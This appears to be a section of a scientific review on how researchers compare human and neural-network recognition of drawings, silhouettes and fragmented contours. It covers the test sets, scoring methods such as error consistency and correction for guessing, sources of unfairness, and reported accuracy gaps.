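### Contours in pieces

To study how observers use the lines that remain after texture is removed, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) broke the contours of objects into separate fragments in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*. Recognising the object then requires joining the fragments into a whole, which psychologists call contour integration.

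One set of test images was made from photographs in BOSS, a bank of pictures of everyday objects without backgrounds. It has four objects in each of 12 categories, chosen because at least 90% of 46 people agreed on the name when asked to name similar objects freely: truck, cup, bowl, binoculars, glasses, hat, pan, sewing machine, shovel, banana, boot and lamp. Software extracted each object's contours and then placed small elements along them.

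The number of elements varies over nine levels, from 12% to 100% of the maximum that fits along the contours without overlap. The levels are spaced logarithmically, so each has about 30% more elements than the one before. Each level has two versions, one made of short segments that point along the contour and one made of dots, which the team calls phosphenes. Both show where the contour passes, but only the segments show its direction. If an observer does better with segments than with dots, the direction must have helped.

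The 864 fragmented pictures cover 12 categories with four objects each, and each object appears at nine levels in two versions. The 48 photographs and 48 unbroken contour images serve as baselines. The unbroken contours also lack colour and texture and look unlike photographs, so if a network recognises them but fails on the fragments, missing texture cannot explain the failure. The network has trouble with either the gaps or the new kind of picture they create. Lonnqvist and colleagues kept the pictures private until they submitted the paper, so none of the networks could have trained on them.

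*MindSet: Vision*, a toolbox by Biscione and colleagues, breaks up existing line drawings. Its 36 drawings, each of a different ImageNet category, come from Baker and colleagues' 2018 study of global shape. One program replaces the lines with dots, and the user sets the size of the dots and the distance between them. Another lays a grid over the drawing and deletes the contour in some of the cells. It produces two pictures, each containing only the segments deleted from the other.

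The grid does not follow the object's structure. Depending on its angle and spacing, it may cut at the concavities between parts, where gaps impaired recognition most in Biederman's experiments, or in places where viewers can easily fill in the gaps. Biscione and colleagues write that people find the default images trivial to identify, which is plausible for small gaps, but they do not supply human data with the toolbox. A coarser grid creates a new test, which researchers need to try on people before using it on models.

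A third program removes the line. It fills the inside of the drawing with a repeated letter, digit or punctuation mark, at a random size and angle, and leaves the background plain, so the object's boundary is where the pattern stops. A dog might be filled with question marks, for example, which gives the picture a texture unrelated to the object. Users can also fill the background with characters, and the team found that this can turn an easy picture into a hard one.

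The toolbox also includes 360 silhouettes from work by Nicholas Baker and James Elder, 40 for each of nine ImageNet categories, and it can turn a folder of line drawings into silhouettes. Such software makes it easy to produce thousands of test pictures, such as dotted versions of 36 drawings. Tests on those pictures can show precisely how dot spacing affects recognition of the 36 objects, but they provide much less evidence about objects in general.

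### Objects built from a few shapes

Fragments keep an object's proportions but damage its contours, while cartoons distort the proportions and leave the contours mostly intact. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026) used 24 items, including a runner, a giraffe, a cherry and a key, each as a photograph, a line drawing and a geometric drawing.

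The geometric drawings contain only lines, ellipses, triangles and rectangles. The designers could use at most ten of these shapes per picture, and could stretch and rotate them but not distort them in other ways. A fish, for example, is an ellipse with a triangle for its tail. The drawing keeps almost none of a real fish's contour, so an observer has to recognise it from the rough shapes of its parts and how they are arranged.

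The team made the line drawings in this set by running the HED detector on photographs and then simplifying the lines by hand until they looked like human drawings. They used new photographs rather than the ones in the set, so a network can't match a drawing to a photograph just by finding the same contours in the same places, as it can with edge images and, to some extent, with the drawings of Singer and colleagues. This makes the drawings better for testing whether a network recognises the same kind of thing in two formats, but worse for measuring how much accuracy depends on texture alone, because pose and outline change too.

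### Settings that can change the score

Test sets differ in whether they show black lines on white or white lines on black. Geirhos and colleagues used black on white, while the default in *MindSet: Vision* is white on black. If the lines cover 5% of a picture, its average brightness is 95% of the maximum in the first case and 5% in the second. A person sees the same object in both versions, but a network receives inverted pixel values, and training on photographs doesn't guarantee that it will treat the two alike. Testing both versions is easy and shows whether a low score depends on this choice.

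Many networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so researchers have to shrink larger drawings, which can make thin lines fainter. For example, a drawing 448 pixels wide might have black lines one pixel thick on a white background. If each new pixel is the average of a two-by-two block of old ones, a vertical line fills half of each block it crosses and becomes mid-grey, so the network gets a fainter drawing than the one the researcher saw on screen.

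The detail people can see in the pictures also depends on viewing distance. Geirhos and colleagues showed their 224-pixel pictures at a width of 3 degrees of visual angle, about the width of two fingers at arm's length. Each pixel covered about 0.8 minutes of arc, and someone with normal sight can just separate details about 1 minute apart. Observers could see single lines clearly, but dense strokes of fur one pixel apart may have blurred into grey, while the network received the exact value of every pixel. Lonnqvist and colleagues used a width of 8 degrees, which makes this difference between people and the network less likely.

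If a test's photographs have natural backgrounds and its drawings have none, some of the accuracy lost on the drawings may come from the missing background. The sets by Geirhos and colleagues and by Singer and colleagues avoid this by removing the background from the photographs as well. This makes the photographs slightly unusual, since few objects in ImageNet appear on plain white or grey.

The choice of base photographs can affect the result just as much. In the texture paper, Geirhos and colleagues kept a photograph only if all four of their networks classified it correctly. They did this for another experiment, in which they combined the shape of one object with the texture of another and needed networks that could recognize both objects. The silhouettes and edge images were made from the same photographs, so the selection affects them too.

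Testing a network only on objects it classifies correctly in photographs can raise its accuracy on drawings. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 photographs correctly, and gets the drawings right for 50 of those 80 objects and 5 of the other 20. Its accuracy on drawings is 55% for all 100 objects and 62.5% for the selected 80. If people get 95% of the drawings right in both cases, the selection reduces the gap between people and the network from 40 to 32.5 percentage points.

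| Invented example | All 100 objects | Only the 80 the network knows |
|---|---|---|
| Network on photographs | 80% | 100% |
| Network on drawings | 55% | 62.5% |
| Drop from photographs to drawings | 25 points | 37.5 points |
| Gap between people and network on drawings | 40 points | 32.5 points |

The selection guarantees the network a perfect score on the photographs, which makes its drop from photographs to drawings look larger. It also removes objects that are difficult for the network, so the gap between people and the network on drawings looks smaller. The selection in the texture paper therefore probably did not create the large gap between people and networks on edge images, and may have reduced it. A newer network that had no part in the selection is not guaranteed a perfect score on the photographs.

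Selecting pictures that people recognise similarly favours people. Pajot and colleagues report that the geometric drawings come from a larger collection, from which the designers kept only those that ten adults named with over 90% accuracy. High human accuracy on the final set therefore follows from the selection. The set is still reasonable for testing whether networks can recognise pictures that are clear to people, but it can't show how well people recognise geometric drawings in general, because the designers removed the drawings that people named less accurately.

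| Set | Test pictures | How the team made them | What remains of the object | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge images, Geirhos and colleagues | 160 in 16 categories | Canny detector on photographs | Outline and inner edges | Lines from fur, shadow and reflections |
| Silhouettes, Geirhos and colleagues | 160 in 16 categories | Automatic tracing, then correction by hand | Outer boundary and real holes | Some objects become ambiguous |
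| Drawings and sketches, Singer and colleagues | 42 drawings and 42 sketches | Professional artist, to match photographs | Contours, with distortions in the sketches | One picture per object and style |
| ImageNet-Sketch, Wang and colleagues | 50,000 or 50,889 in 1,000 categories | Web search, then cleaning by hand | Varies with the style of the drawing | Altered copies, shading, no matching photographs |
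| Fragmented contours, Lonnqvist and colleagues | 864 in 12 categories | Segments or dots along contours from photographs | Position of the contour, and its direction in segments | Only 48 different objects |
| Line drawings, Biscione and colleagues | 36, plus any number of variants | Software that dots, cuts or fills existing drawings | Contours, or the layout that they outline | Same 36 objects throughout, no human data supplied |
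| Silhouettes, Biscione and colleagues | 360 in 9 categories | Taken from Baker and Elder | Outer boundary | Few categories |
| Geometric drawings, Pajot and colleagues | 24 | At most ten simple shapes each | Rough form and arrangement of parts | Only pictures that people had already recognised |

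## How are people and models scored on the same images, and what makes the comparison unfair?

A person shown a drawing of a dog calls it a dog, while a network trained on ImageNet assigns probabilities to 1,000 categories, many of them individual dog breeds. To compare the two, researchers have to get the same kind of answer from both, and every way of doing this can favour one side.

### A trial of 2.2 seconds

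The texture paper's human scores for edge images and silhouettes come from a procedure that Geirhos and colleagues describe in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. The observer sits in a dark chamber with their chin on a rest. A small square marks the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds. The picture then appears for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask of random noise for another 200. Then 16 category icons appear for 1.5 seconds, and the observer clicks the one that fits best, guessing if unsure.

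Five of the categories are animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five are vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane), and the other six are household objects (chair, oven, clock, bottle, knife and keyboard). Observers can change their answer while the icons are visible, and the last click counts. Trials without a click count as errors and made up 1.9% of trials on average.

Other teams use different display times and numbers of answer choices. Lonnqvist and colleagues offered 12 categories for their fragmented contours, while Ayzenberg and Lourenco gave preschoolers two choices.

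### From 1,000 classes to 16 categories

Geirhos and colleagues converted the network's probabilities for ImageNet's classes into the 16 categories that people chose from by clicking icons. They matched classes to categories using WordNet, a database that records which words name kinds of other things. A German shepherd is a kind of dog, so the probability for "German shepherd" counts towards "dog". They ignored classes that belong to none of the 16 categories.

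They then added up the probabilities in each category and took the category with the highest total as the network's answer. Two years later, in *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) averaged the probabilities instead. Adding and averaging can give different answers, as an invented output for a drawing of a knife shows.

| Category | Classes | Probability of each class | Sum | Average |
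|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella (not among the 16) | 1 | 0.50 | ignored | ignored |
| Dog | 120 | 0.002 | 0.24 | 0.002 |
| Knife | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The network's top choice among all 1,000 classes is "umbrella". Summing the class probabilities within each category gives "dog", while averaging them gives "knife", which is correct. Averaging makes more sense for a test with equally many pictures in each category, because it removes the advantage "dog" gets from ImageNet's many dog classes. ImageNet has roughly the same number of photographs for each class, so about 12% of its training pictures show dogs, which makes "dog" a reasonable guess for a network that can't recognise a drawing.

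Ignoring classes outside the 16 categories helps the network under either rule, because it can't lose a point by answering "umbrella". This is fair if people also have to choose from the same 16 categories, shown as icons.

### Why the picture disappears so soon

An ordinary network passes a picture through its layers once. In the brain, later visual areas also send signals back to earlier ones, and a person with enough time can look again at a doubtful part. Geirhos and colleagues keep the display short and add the mask so that people's processing is closer to a single pass. In 200 milliseconds people can look at only one point, but this is long enough to identify objects in ordinary photographs. The mask interrupts processing that would otherwise continue after the picture disappears. Wichmann and Geirhos add that the time limit on the response favours perception over reasoning.

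One objection is that short viewing times handicap people, especially with pictures that are hard to make out. In Biederman's experiment with damaged drawings, for instance, people needed more than 100 milliseconds to accurately name even the drawings whose gaps could be filled in. The handicap matters more when a network beats people, because more time might reverse the result. If people are already ahead after 200 milliseconds, more time would probably only increase their lead.

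A short display probably does not make people and models comparable either. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) point out in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that display time has no direct equivalent in a network that keeps no memory from one moment to the next. They also note that any network with feedback that runs for a fixed number of steps can be rewritten as a deeper network without feedback, which blurs the distinction between the two. Geirhos and colleagues claim only that the mask reduces feedback in the brain as much as such an experiment can. Observers also have 1.5 seconds to respond, which gives them some time to think about what they saw.

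The best remedy is to test people at several display durations and with no time limit, and report all the scores. Short displays measure rapid recognition, and long ones measure how much information the picture contains.

### Correcting for guesses

An observer who recognises nothing still gets some answers right by guessing. The chance of a correct guess is 6.25% with 16 categories and 8.33% with 12. The corrected accuracy is (a − c) ÷ (1 − c), where a is the measured accuracy and c is the chance of a correct guess. It is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect score.

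In the earlier invented example, the classifier that used both texture and shape scored 62.5% on drawings. Correcting for guessing among 16 choices gives (0.625 − 0.0625) ÷ (1 − 0.0625) = 0.60, the share of drawings it could classify from shape. The same 62.5% becomes 0.59 with 12 choices and only 0.25 with two. The correction therefore matters little when comparing a 12-category test with a 16-category one, but a great deal when comparing either with a two-choice test.

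Correcting for guessing noticeably reduces low scores. In the data that Geirhos and colleagues list in *Beyond accuracy*, ResNet-50 classified 14% of edge images correctly when choosing among 16 categories. The correction lowers that score to 8%.

The formula assumes that an observer either recognises the object or guesses evenly among all the options. Someone who can tell that a silhouette shows an animal, but not which one, has five options left and will guess correctly 20% of the time. Corrected accuracy can therefore be the same for an observer who recognises a few objects fully and one who recognises many partly. A table of the answers each observer gave for each category shows the difference.

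### How much a small set of pictures can tell

Singer and colleagues' set has 42 line drawings. If a network named 6 of them correctly, its accuracy would be 14%. If the 42 are a random sample of similar drawings, the network's accuracy on all such drawings could plausibly be from 7% to 28% (a 95% interval by Wilson's method, which works well for small samples). With 23 correct out of 160, also 14%, the interval would narrow to between 10% and 21%.

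Running the network again adds no information, because it gives the same answers to the same pictures. Testing more people gives a better estimate of how well people do on these pictures, but not of how well they would do on others. For example, ten observers who each see the same 160 silhouettes give 1,600 answers about only 160 pictures.

Comparing two observers picture by picture is more precise than comparing their separate intervals. Suppose that one network gets 6 of 42 drawings right and another gets 12, with intervals of 7% to 28% and 17% to 44%. The intervals overlap, but if the better network got the same 6 drawings right and 6 more, then all six disagreements favoured it. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either network, a result this lopsided would occur only about 3% of the time.

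### Do people and networks fail on the same pictures?

Two observers can each get 80% of the pictures right and fail on completely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed error consistency to detect this. It compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen if their errors were unrelated.

For example, one observer gets 90 of 100 pictures right, another gets 80 right, and they are either both right or both wrong on 80 pictures. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree in this way on 74 pictures on average.

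| | Second observer right | Second observer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First observer right | 75 (72) | 15 (18) |
| First observer wrong | 5 (8) | 5 (2) |

The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Error consistency, or κ (kappa), is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by the largest value that difference can take: (0.80 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74) = 0.23. A κ of 0 means that the observers agree as often as chance would produce, a negative value means that they agree less often, and 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same pictures.

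The measure ignores which wrong answer an observer gave. If a person mistakes a silhouette of a cat for a dog and a network mistakes it for a truck, the measure counts this as agreement because both are wrong. A person and a network can therefore have a high κ even if they use quite different methods, and Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a similar strategy.

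They calculated κ for ten people and 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. On edge images, consistency between people and networks was close to zero, and networks that classified photographs better than AlexNet were no more consistent with people than AlexNet was. On silhouettes, consistency with people rose with ImageNet accuracy. Networks were more consistent with each other than people were with each other. The highest κ, 0.79, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have very different depths and connections. The team concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies.

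For edge images, however, the low κ adds almost nothing to the accuracy gap between people and networks. When two observers differ in accuracy, they can't agree on every picture, so κ can't reach 1. The paper gives a formula for the highest possible agreement, which is 1 minus the difference between the two accuracies. Applying it to the average accuracies gives the following limits:

| Pictures | People's average accuracy | Networks' average accuracy | Highest possible κ |
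|---|---|---|---|
| Edge images | 87.2% | 22.8% | 0.08 |
| Silhouettes | 75.4% | 45.1% | 0.42 |

(The paper's text gives 54% as the networks' average on silhouettes, but the individual scores it lists average 45%.)

An average network would have a κ close to zero on edge images even if it were right only on pictures that people also got right. Two equally accurate people can reach 1, so comparing their κ directly with that of a person and a network is misleading.

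The same applies to the paper's results for cue-conflict images, which have the shape of one object and the texture of another. When only answers that matched the shape counted as correct, κ was 0.33 between people and 0.07 between people and ResNet-50. But people averaged 77.5% correct and ResNet-50 only 18%, so κ between them could hardly have exceeded 0.12.

The silhouette results are more informative because the accuracies are closer, but the limit also varies between networks, from about 0.19 for the least accurate, SqueezeNet 1.0, to 0.59 for the most accurate, ResNet-152. Some of the rise in consistency may reflect the higher limit.

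The claim that models and people use different strategies is supported much better by results from models about as accurate as people than by the near-zero error consistency on edge images. Wichmann and Geirhos report that some of the 52 models tested on the suite of 17 out-of-distribution sets matched or exceeded people's overall accuracy, but even the best had only about half as much error consistency with people as people had with one another. Athreya and Malladi's silhouette study also found that most of the models that outscored people made different mistakes from them.

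Error consistency also helps test whether feedback explains people's advantage. CORnet-S is a network with feedback-like connections, designed to resemble the visual areas of the primate brain. In Geirhos and colleagues' data, it got 25% of edge images right, within the 14% to 38% range of the 16 ordinary networks. On cue-conflict images, its error consistency (κ) was 0.71 with ResNet-50 but only 0.07 with people. At least in this design, adding feedback did not make a network behave like a person.

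### When people and models answer in different ways

In Singer and colleagues' labelling study, people could type any word, whereas a classifier has to choose from its labels. Free naming is harder in one respect, because people can't arrive at "clock" by ruling out 15 other objects. But it also lets them give answers such as "some kind of tool", which a classifier can't. Researchers also have to decide whether "hound" or "puppy" counts as "dog".

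Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes how a fixed list of labels can make a network look stranger than it is. Some networks confidently label patterns that mean nothing to people, for example by classifying a field of black, white and grey bars as a crossword puzzle. Zhou and Firestone showed people such patterns together with the network's label and one or more other labels. People chose the network's label more often than chance would predict. They were picking the best available answer, as a network must, and didn't think they were looking at a crossword. The remedy is to give people and networks the same list, as the 16-icon procedure does.

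Researchers can also score the network more leniently, for example by accepting any of its five best guesses, as the ImageNet competition did. Comparing that score with the score of people who gave one answer each would be unfair. The network's advantage would be even larger with a short list of categories, since five different random guesses among 16 categories include the right one 31% of the time. A fair comparison would count only the network's first choice or, as Firestone suggests, ask people for a ranked list too.

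Multimodal models, which take a picture and a written question and reply in words, raise the same problems as free naming. If a researcher asks what a picture shows, "a black silhouette on a white background" is a correct reply that names no category. The model might also refuse to answer. Suppose it names 85 of 100 drawings correctly, gets 5 wrong and gives no usable answer for the other 10. Its accuracy is 85% if those 10 count as errors and 94% if the researcher leaves them out. Geirhos and colleagues count people's missing clicks as errors, so researchers should also count a model's refusals as errors and report their number separately.

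The wording of the question can also affect the score. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that extra task demands can hide what a model can do. A model might recognise a drawing but fail to follow a complicated instruction about how to answer. Researchers can guard against this by listing the permitted categories, trying several wordings and checking that the model follows the same instructions with photographs. They should choose the final wording using pictures outside the test, because choosing the wording that scores best on the test gives the model several attempts.

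### Human scores that nobody measured

In the 2026 study of geometric drawings, Pajot and colleagues gave the task only to the networks and assumed the human score. For each photograph, they ranked the 24 drawings by how close each was to it in the network's representation, and recorded the rank of the drawing that showed the same thing. A perfect network would always score 1, and random ordering would average 12.5. The best network averaged 2.2. The team set the human rank at 1 on the grounds that people recognise all the drawings immediately.

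This is a reasonable guess, since ten adults had named each of these drawings with over 90% accuracy. But that leaves room for errors, and naming a drawing is a different task from matching it to a photograph. If people put the right drawing first nine times out of ten and second otherwise, their average rank would be 1.1. The network would still do worse, but we can't know the exact gap until people do the matching task. The comparison also favours the networks in one way, because the team used each network's best-performing layer.

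Researchers who use the *MindSet: Vision* toolbox face a similar problem because it comes without human data. They can measure a human score in a small experiment instead of assuming one.

*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* identifies a general bias behind such assumptions. Researchers examine a machine's successes sceptically, but pay much less attention to how they chose and scored the human comparison. The paper uses Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence.

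A measured human score can also be too high to be useful. On the ordinary ImageNet photographs in *Beyond accuracy*, people and networks both scored about 96%. When scores are this close to the maximum, a real difference in ability may not show up. Error consistency also becomes unstable. If a person and a network each make two errors on 160 photographs, κ is about −0.01 when they share no errors and 0.49 when they share one. Harder pictures solve this problem, particularly in graded sets such as the fragmented contours. For pictures that everyone names correctly, researchers can measure how long people take, as Biederman and Ju did.

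People can also learn during the session, whereas the network's weights stay fixed. The observers in Geirhos and colleagues' distortion experiments practised for about ten minutes, then did 1,120 or 1,280 trials and saw their average score after each block. They never saw the same photograph twice and couldn't tell from an average score which answers were wrong, so they had little to learn from directly. But by the end they had seen hundreds of distorted pictures, while a network trained only on ordinary photographs had seen none. The edge and silhouette tests had only 160 trials each. Researchers can check for learning by comparing the first trials with the last, and limit it by using ordinary photographs for practice.

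Fatigue works in the opposite direction. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that an algorithm doesn't tire, however many trials it does. If every observer saw the pictures in the same order, they might all make more errors on the last ones, which would raise their error consistency for reasons unrelated to vision. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann therefore recommend a new random order for each person.

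### Choosing the pictures and the competitors

The texture paper kept only photographs that all four of its networks classified correctly, which probably reduced the gap between people and networks on drawings. Selecting pictures based on how well people recognise them can create a gap where none exists. Funke and colleagues examined a well-known example of this, a study by Ullman and colleagues of how small a piece of a photograph can be before people no longer recognise the object.

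Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until most people failed to recognise them. Recognition dropped abruptly. The share of correct answers fell by 0.71 on average between a piece people could recognise and a slightly smaller one they could not. The drop was only 0.14 for computer models tested on the same pieces. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lacked.

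But these pieces were at the limit of what people could recognise, and there was no reason to expect a model's limit to be in the same place. Funke and colleagues repeated the search with a BagNet, using the network's own successes and failures to determine where to stop. On the pieces this search selected, the network's estimated probability for the correct category fell by 0.99 on average. The network and people relied on different pieces of the picture, but both showed a sharp drop. The test covered only one network, and an unusual one, since each of its units receives only a small patch of the image. The result still shows that the original contrast came at least partly from the choice of pictures.

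For drawings, the simplest remedy is to choose the objects before testing anyone. If researchers need to exclude unclear pictures, they can also report scores for the full set.

Comparing the average person with the best of many models favours the models, especially on a small set of pictures, where the top model will owe some of its lead to luck. The average also hides a wide range of individual scores. In the data of Geirhos and colleagues, people scored between 61% and 96% on edge images and between 64% and 85% on silhouettes. A fairer comparison shows every person and every model. That does not change the result for these data, because the best network scored 38% on edge images and 56% on silhouettes, below the least accurate person on both.

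The opposite mistake is to test one old network and draw conclusions about networks in general. Wichmann and Geirhos counted abstracts at a 2022 vision science conference and found that 13 mentioned AlexNet, then ten years old, and only five mentioned transformers. They recommend that anyone who uses AlexNet also test a current model.

### Performance and competence

Firestone argues that these problems have a common form. He borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does when tested). An English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Performance can fall short of competence because of limits that have little to do with the knowledge being tested, such as poor memory or an unsuitable way of answering.

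Developmental psychologists have long faced this problem. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall, but this may be because they can't control their hands well. When researchers showed them objects that appeared to float without support, they stared longer, as if surprised. This better test revealed knowledge that the babies' ordinary behaviour had hidden.

Better tests can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language instead. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. His vocal tract couldn't explain this failure, so it was stronger evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn grammar.

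Firestone recommends making comparisons with machines fairer by giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each. The fixed list of labels and the brief display give people a machine's limits, while Funke and colleagues' search for recognisable pieces adapts the task. To give a machine human limits, an experimenter could blur a drawing as much as the eye would at the observer's viewing distance before feeding it to the network. If the network's score on an edge image of a bear then rose, dense lines of fur that people can't resolve would partly explain its lower score without the blur.

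The distinction can be misused, because anyone who believes that a network understands shape can blame every failure on some limit of the test. To prevent this, researchers must be able to remove or measure the limit. If a network still fails on drawings after they have matched the answers, the pictures and the blur, those limits don't explain the failure. The network may still hold shape information that its final layers don't use, and training a classifier on the activity of its layers can help test this.

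Even careful use of the distinction can lead to the wrong conclusion. Firestone cites experiments by Kim and colleagues, in which networks failed to learn to tell whether two shapes were the same or different, as a probable example of a deep difference. The task gave people and networks the same two labels, and human limits couldn't explain why people did better. But the networks had at most six layers. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the same kind of problem, using 28,000 pictures instead of a million, and it reached high accuracy. The test was fair to the networks Kim and colleagues used, but those networks weren't representative of networks in general.

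In their checklist for comparing people and machines, Funke and colleagues ask researchers to isolate the property they are studying, match the conditions for people and machines, distinguish a mechanism that is sufficient for a task from one that is necessary, test whether a result holds under other conditions, and resist interpreting machines in human terms.

They use a test made entirely of lines to show why the last three matter. Each picture contained one main contour, either closed or with a gap, among several shorter pieces of line. People identified the closed contours with 88% accuracy. After training on such pictures, a ResNet-50 reached 99.95%. People are thought to solve this task by following the contour as a whole, but the network's accuracy alone doesn't show that it does the same.

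However, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance when the team changed the width or colour of the lines, while people scored 91% with white lines instead of black. A BagNet, which could use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels and so couldn't follow a whole contour, also reached nearly 90% on the original task. It mostly relied on the loose end of a short line, which occurred only in open contours. The ResNet-50 probably used some other cue, since it still did well when the surrounding pieces also had short lines, whereas the BagNet failed. Without the additional tests, the high score would have looked like evidence of human-like vision.

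In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that a model can predict people's responses to a large collection of pictures without using the same features they do. They want researchers to judge models as psychologists test hypotheses, with experiments that change a chosen property. Golan and colleagues replied the same year that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis. On this view, a failed experiment counts against the network tested, and one with a different design or training may pass. The same-different task supports this reply, since small networks failed where a larger one succeeded.

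Controlled experiments are still needed despite the reply, because a network that passes may have used a cue such as the loose end of a line. Comparing Lonnqvist and colleagues' segments with their dots isolates one property, the direction of the contour, whereas replacing a photograph with an edge image changes too many properties at once.

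## How large are the accuracy gaps?

Between 2016 and 2020, networks trained on ImageNet photographs recognised at most slightly more than half of silhouettes, and far fewer outlines and edge images. People recognised most of these pictures. Multimodal models now match people's accuracy on complete line drawings and silhouettes, and many exceed it. Classifiers that choose among ImageNet's 1,000 labels are still less accurate than people on simple drawings.

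Each team used its own pictures and its own rule for counting an answer as correct, so the scores below don't form a single upward trend.

### Silhouettes of everyday objects, 2016

Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, tested three convolutional networks (CaffeNet, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet) on 61 objects from a standard set of coloured drawings. The networks had been trained only on photographs. Each object appeared in colour, in greyscale and as a silhouette. A network's top guess counted as correct only if it matched the object's label exactly. Thirty people, ten for each version, saw each picture for 100 milliseconds and chose from a list of 657 names.

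The networks named 80% to 90% of the coloured drawings correctly, and GoogLeNet did as well as people. Removing colour lowered the networks' accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and removing everything inside the outline lowered it by another 30. Baker and colleagues put the silhouette score at about 40%. People also found silhouettes considerably harder than the coloured drawings, so part of the networks' drop was probably due to information missing from the silhouettes.

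Even the easiest pictures in this test were drawings, so the 45-point drop does not measure the difference between photographs and drawings. The high scores on the colour drawings show that these networks could recognise at least one kind of picture they had not trained on.

Kubilius and colleagues treated the silhouette result as a success, since random guessing among 1,000 labels is right 0.1% of the time. Some of the errors also made sense, such as "grasshopper" for a bee, though others, such as "whistle" for a lion, didn't. Baker and colleagues thought 40% could be called either a success or a failure, because a network could hardly score that well without some information about shape, but people did much better. The two readings are compatible, because a network can beat chance with much less shape information than it needs to match people.

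The list of possible answers also helped the networks somewhat. A network with no category for hats can more easily answer "iron", and Kubilius and colleagues suspected that this explained some of the cases in which a network beat people. The 40% figure is out of date, as it describes networks that are more than ten years old.

### Glass figurines, outlines and silhouettes, 2018

Two years later, Baker and colleagues obtained much lower scores with some kinds of picture. They collected 20 photographs of glass figurines, 40 outlines and 40 silhouettes from the web. Half of each set showed animals and half showed artefacts (human-made objects). AlexNet and VGG-19 chose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels. The team counted a picture as correct if the right label was among a network's five most probable, which favoured the networks.

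A glass elephant figurine is shaped like an elephant but has the surface of a goblet. Neither VGG-19 nor AlexNet ranked the correct label first for any figurine. VGG-19 ranked it in the top five for two, a great white shark and a grand piano, and AlexNet for none. The piano may have been luck, since VGG-19 then failed on five other glass pianos. Many of VGG-19's wrong answers were glass or metal kitchen objects, such as "water jug" for a peacock. The figurines therefore test networks on misleading surfaces, which is a harder condition than having no surface detail.

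The networks did no better on outlines, which have no misleading surface detail. VGG-19 classified 2 of the 40 outlines correctly and AlexNet classified 1, even though the team accepted "wine bottle" for a beer bottle and "cup" for a coffee mug. On average, the correct label came 328th in the network's ranking. VGG-19 ranked "envelope" first or second for 14 of the outlines, most likely because a photograph of an addressed envelope is also mostly white with thin black marks. People named the outlines easily, including when the team mixed them with photographs.

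The networks did much better on silhouettes. With five guesses per image, VGG-19 got 20 of 40 right (50%) and AlexNet got 15. VGG-19's first guess was correct for only 12 (30%). In a later experiment, ten students saw 24 intact silhouettes for one second each and named 97% of them correctly.

VGG-19 recognised the silhouettes of 13 of the 20 artefacts and 7 of the 20 animals. By itself, this is weak evidence that artefacts are easier for it, because a difference at least this large would occur about 11% of the time if both kinds were equally easy. When the team filled the silhouettes with the texture of a different object, the correct shape label was in the top five for 7 artefacts and 1 animal. This test used the same 40 shapes, so it doesn't independently confirm the pattern. The few outlines that VGG-19 recognised were also all artefacts.

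Baker and colleagues suggest several reasons why networks may recognise artefacts by outline more easily than animals. Artefacts often have a distinctive part, such as the curve of a French horn, whereas many animals have similar legs and backs and differ mainly in their proportions. An animal's outline also changes with its pose. And since a sofa can have almost any pattern, a network may learn to rely less on an artefact's surface than on an animal's fur.

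### Why silhouettes were easier than outlines

Baker and colleagues turned their 40 silhouettes into outlines and also tried the silhouettes in other colours. The four versions have the same outer boundary, so any accuracy gap between silhouettes and outlines can't be due to one set showing easier objects.

| Version of the same 40 shapes | Correct within five guesses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black shape on white | 20 | 50% |
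| Red shape on white | 9 | 22.5% |
| White shape on black | 7 | 17.5% |
| Black outline on white | 3 | 7.5% |

A lack of shape information can't explain these differences, because the network could respond to the boundary of a black camel but usually not to the same boundary drawn as a line. A single score for "shape recognition" would have been 50% with silhouettes or 7.5% with outlines, though the choice makes little difference to people.

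One likely reason is that some photographs contain near-silhouettes. An object in front of a bright light or a sunset comes out almost black. ImageNet presumably includes such photographs, so a black shape on white would be closer to the network's training images than a red one. Colour also suggests particular objects. VGG-19 recognised a black cannon, but its top five answers for a red version included "fire engine".

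The networks may also have had trouble telling which part of the picture was the object. People see a closed outline as the edge of a solid thing. A network has no obvious way to represent that the white inside the line belongs to the object and the white outside doesn't. Several wrong answers for outlines were "hook", "safety pin" and "syringe", which would make sense if the network had treated the line itself as a thin object. Baker and colleagues point out that this can't be the full explanation, because VGG-19 did recognise the mug and the bottle, which are not thin and black.

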